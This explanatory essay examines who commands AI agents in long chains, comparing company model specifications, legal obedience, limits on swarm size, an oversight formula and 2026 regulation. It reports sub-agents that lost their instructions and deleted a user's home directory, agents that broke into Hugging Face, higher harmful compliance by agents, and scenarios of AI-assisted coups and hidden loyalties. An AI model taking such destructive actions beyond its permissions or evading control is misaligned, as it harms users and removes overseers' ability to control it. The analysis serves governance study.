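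The rule must also cover requests between agents, such as the report agent's note asking the payment agent to buy a market study. The payment agent is allowed to use the card, so checking only its permissions would not stop the purchase. The system has to trace the request back to the report agent, which has no authority to spend.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* points out that the power to take back an agent's authority and the power to switch it off can belong to different parties. If the owner withdraws the orchestrator's authority, it is no longer allowed to act for the company, but it may still be running on the supplier's computers. The supplier can switch it off at any time, even without the owner's agreement.

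### Why can the purpose get lost?

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they don't include the owner's reasons for a task. Suppose the owner wants to know whether couriers would buy a cargo bike. The orchestrator tells a sub-agent to survey couriers, the sub-agent tells a second one to survey courier companies, and the second one emails the 50 largest companies. All of them stay within their permissions, but none of them asks the self-employed couriers, who choose and pay for their own bikes. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents that only forward what they receive pass such misunderstandings on.

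Sub-agents can also lose their instructions altogether. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, one participant describes an agent that created several thousand sub-agents. These ran out of context space, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory, which holds the user's files. Some teams were still reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce performance. "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed," one participant said. The study recommends enforcing the most important limits in software rather than in written instructions, and requiring a person to authorise high-risk actions.

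Developers limit their agents in several ways. Of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), nine controlled which data and tools their agents could reach, five gave the agents easier or narrower goals, and three stopped agents that ran over their time or budget. Narrow goals leave the least room for misunderstanding, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent with few permitted actions, though easier to control, is much less useful for general work. Such limits suit an agent that helps customers choose from a catalogue, but they suit an orchestrator poorly because its job is to work out tasks that nobody has listed in advance.

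### Whom do developers tell their models to obey?

An agent also needs to know whose instructions to follow when they conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for how its models should behave, sets out a chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. This makes the models more predictable, since an orchestrator that acted on its own idea of what was good for humanity could overrule anybody. But it also means that a long chain of agents will serve whoever is at the top, within the limits OpenAI has set.

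Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also gives the company more trust than its business customers, and those customers more than users. But the order is less strict, and Claude may refuse a seriously unethical request even from Anthropic. Under the constitution, if a sub-agent tells Claude that the owner has approved a payment, and the sub-agent lacks the authority to approve it, Claude should treat the message as a report of an approval and not as the approval itself. Authority therefore can't grow as messages pass along the chain. Claude also remains responsible for its own conduct within a larger group, and shouldn't go along with other agents that drift towards something harmful, even if they are copies of Claude.

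The constitution applies the same idea to politics. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power needs, and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the people involved are acting openly, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account.

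A long chain makes this kind of refusal difficult. One sub-agent may compile the addresses of journalists while another books vans and a third drafts arrest warrants. Each task looks ordinary, and only the orchestrator has the whole plan. A ministry can also hide a plan from its clerks, but they talk to one another and read the news. A sub-agent may have no information beyond its instructions, so the check works best if the orchestrator refuses.

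Microsoft takes a third approach in the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft code for its own models. The draft should guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

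This would help against an agent that tries to get around a spending limit, but it does less to settle which human should be in control. An AI that always accepts human control protects people from the AI, but not from the person who controls it. Anthropic tries to provide both kinds of protection by asking Claude not to resist being stopped or corrected while allowing it to refuse to take part. Allowing an AI to refuse gives it much less power than a right to intervene would, because its operator can still use another agent.

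All three documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, and models don't always behave that way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests as agents than as chatbots. A developer that tests refusals only in conversation may therefore overestimate how often its models will refuse in a chain of agents.

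### Should AI follow the law rather than its operator?

Forethought wants developers to make AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with coups. The law has some advantages over an operator's orders because it is public, no single person writes it, and courts can settle what it means. It would also give every agent in a chain the same standard, no matter how much of the original instruction was lost as agents passed it down.

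But many dangerous orders are legal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some staff ask for ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would reduce productivity. The AI then follows unethical but legal orders, which could include building secret loyalties into the next model. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to value checks on power even where no law requires them, since laws may fail to anticipate capable AI or may change for the worse. This leaves more to Claude's own judgment, which supporters of a purely legal standard want to avoid.

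People also disagree about what the law requires. If the president's lawyers interpret it for the government's AI, the president largely commands the AI. If the model interprets the law itself, its interpretation depends heavily on how its developer trained it. Courts have the best claim to decide, but they can take months over a question that an agent has to answer in seconds. A model could obey orders that are clearly legal, refuse those that are clearly illegal, and wait for a court to rule on the unclear ones. But during a coup, waiting helps whoever moved first. Courts can also give the wrong answer. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a president demands AI officials that put presidential directives first, and the judiciary, under pressure, lets the plan go ahead.

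I think writing better rules is even less useful for settling who can change the model, because any rule lasts only until somebody retrains or replaces the model.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* makes the related objection that a good public specification offers little comfort if the models inside the company follow a different one.

Forethought proposes dividing control. It wants safeguards that even senior executives can't remove alone, military AI from several suppliers, and a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. If a tenth of an army's AI systems could be enough for a coup, each commander would have to control less than a tenth, so the army would need at least eleven separate commands. The rule would achieve little if a head of state could give orders to all of them.

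The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes involving the legislature earlier. The US Congress would designate certain high-risk areas of government and ban specified types of AI there by default. To use AI in one of these areas, the president would have to get Congress to approve a detailed proposal that included the planned safeguards and the permitted and prohibited uses. The approval would have to cover later changes, or a president could win approval for one model and then install a very different one as an update. Approval would be a weak check whenever the president's party had a loyal majority in Congress.

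### Should the law limit the number of agents?

*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, believes a person needs to follow what the agents do, which is possible with "perhaps fewer than ten". Researchers at Google DeepMind hope agents can monitor one another, but Davenport doubts that this can replace monitoring by people.

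Ten is a guess, and the right number depends on the work. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers a way to calculate how much review a given job needs. Let a be the share of tasks that agents get right on their own, q the share that must be right after review, and c the share of errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. The reviewer must then check at least

(q − a) / ((1 − a) × c)

of the tasks. Suppose the owner can review 50 tasks a week, catches 65% of errors and wants 80% of the results to be right. If agents get 55% right on their own, the owner must check 85% of their work and can delegate about 58 tasks a week. If they get 75% right, the owner need check only 31% and can delegate about 162. But if 95% of the results must be right, even checking everything isn't enough. A fixed limit of ten agents would be needlessly strict for some work and too lenient for other work.

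Azevedo also shows how review can make agents look better than they are. If agents get two-thirds of their tasks right and a reviewer corrects 70% of the errors, 90% of the finished work is right. A regulator who saw only the finished work might allow more agents per reviewer, and quality would fall because each reviewer could check only a smaller share of the work. Any limit on agents per reviewer should therefore depend on how accurate the agents are before review.

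A strict limit on how many agents each person supervises could mean that the hardest problems need many more supervisors or take much longer to solve. About 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, although OpenAI couldn't rule out that they had benefited from a human researcher's private data. With one person for every ten agents, that run would have needed 1,000 supervisors. If the run had taken a day, ten agents working at the same speed would have needed almost three years to do the same work.

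A limit of ten would hinder many ordinary jobs much less. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that swarms add dramatically to what AI can do. *Many Multi-Agent Systems Are a Workaround, Not a Destination*, by lambpetros, describes tests in which a University of British Columbia team turned groups of agents into single agents with several skills. The single agents produced results of comparable quality with 53.7% fewer tokens and in about half the time. The limit would hardly affect most chapters of the cargo-bike report, though it would slow the search through 200 dealers' websites.

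Lawmakers would also have to define a swarm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were each supposed to be working alone, so a ban on deliberate swarms wouldn't have covered the test until the agents found one another. A limit on how many agents a company runs at once would have covered it, but would also forbid thousands of harmless agents that answer separate customers. Limiting what agents may spend or delete without approval would be more practical, because nobody would have to decide how many agents there were.

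### Which public rules apply in 2026?

No country had a comprehensive law on AI agents in 2026, according to Forkast's *What Is Agent Compliance?*. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating who commands them, through its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act also requires a form of approval by several principals for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it.

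An orchestrator that writes a market report wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but one that chooses a photographer from thirty applicants might. The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow sixteenfold during the shorter delay. The duties also won't guarantee that the person in charge understands enough decisions to have real authority over them.

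Members of the US Congress introduced several bills after the break-in at Hugging Face. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the break-in, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill is meant to protect consumer choice and promote competition among agents (DLA Piper, *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents*, 2026). Choice and competition matter for command because an owner who can easily change suppliers depends less on any one of them.

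Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary government access to new models with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Testing a model before release can reveal dangerous abilities, but it can't determine how much authority customers will later give the model. A shutdown power is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time and is willing to accept the consequences of stopping the system.

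National laws and company rules are hardest to apply when a chain crosses from one company to another. Suppose the bicycle company's orchestrator buys sales figures from a data supplier's agent, which got them from a third company's agent, and the figures turn out to be invented. The owner can withdraw authority only from the bicycle company's own agents. The owner could sue the data supplier, but would first have to find out which agent invented the figures and whom it was working for. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli would prefer an arrangement like financial markets, where different institutions hold different powers. The paper also asks whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach a person with the authority to put it right.
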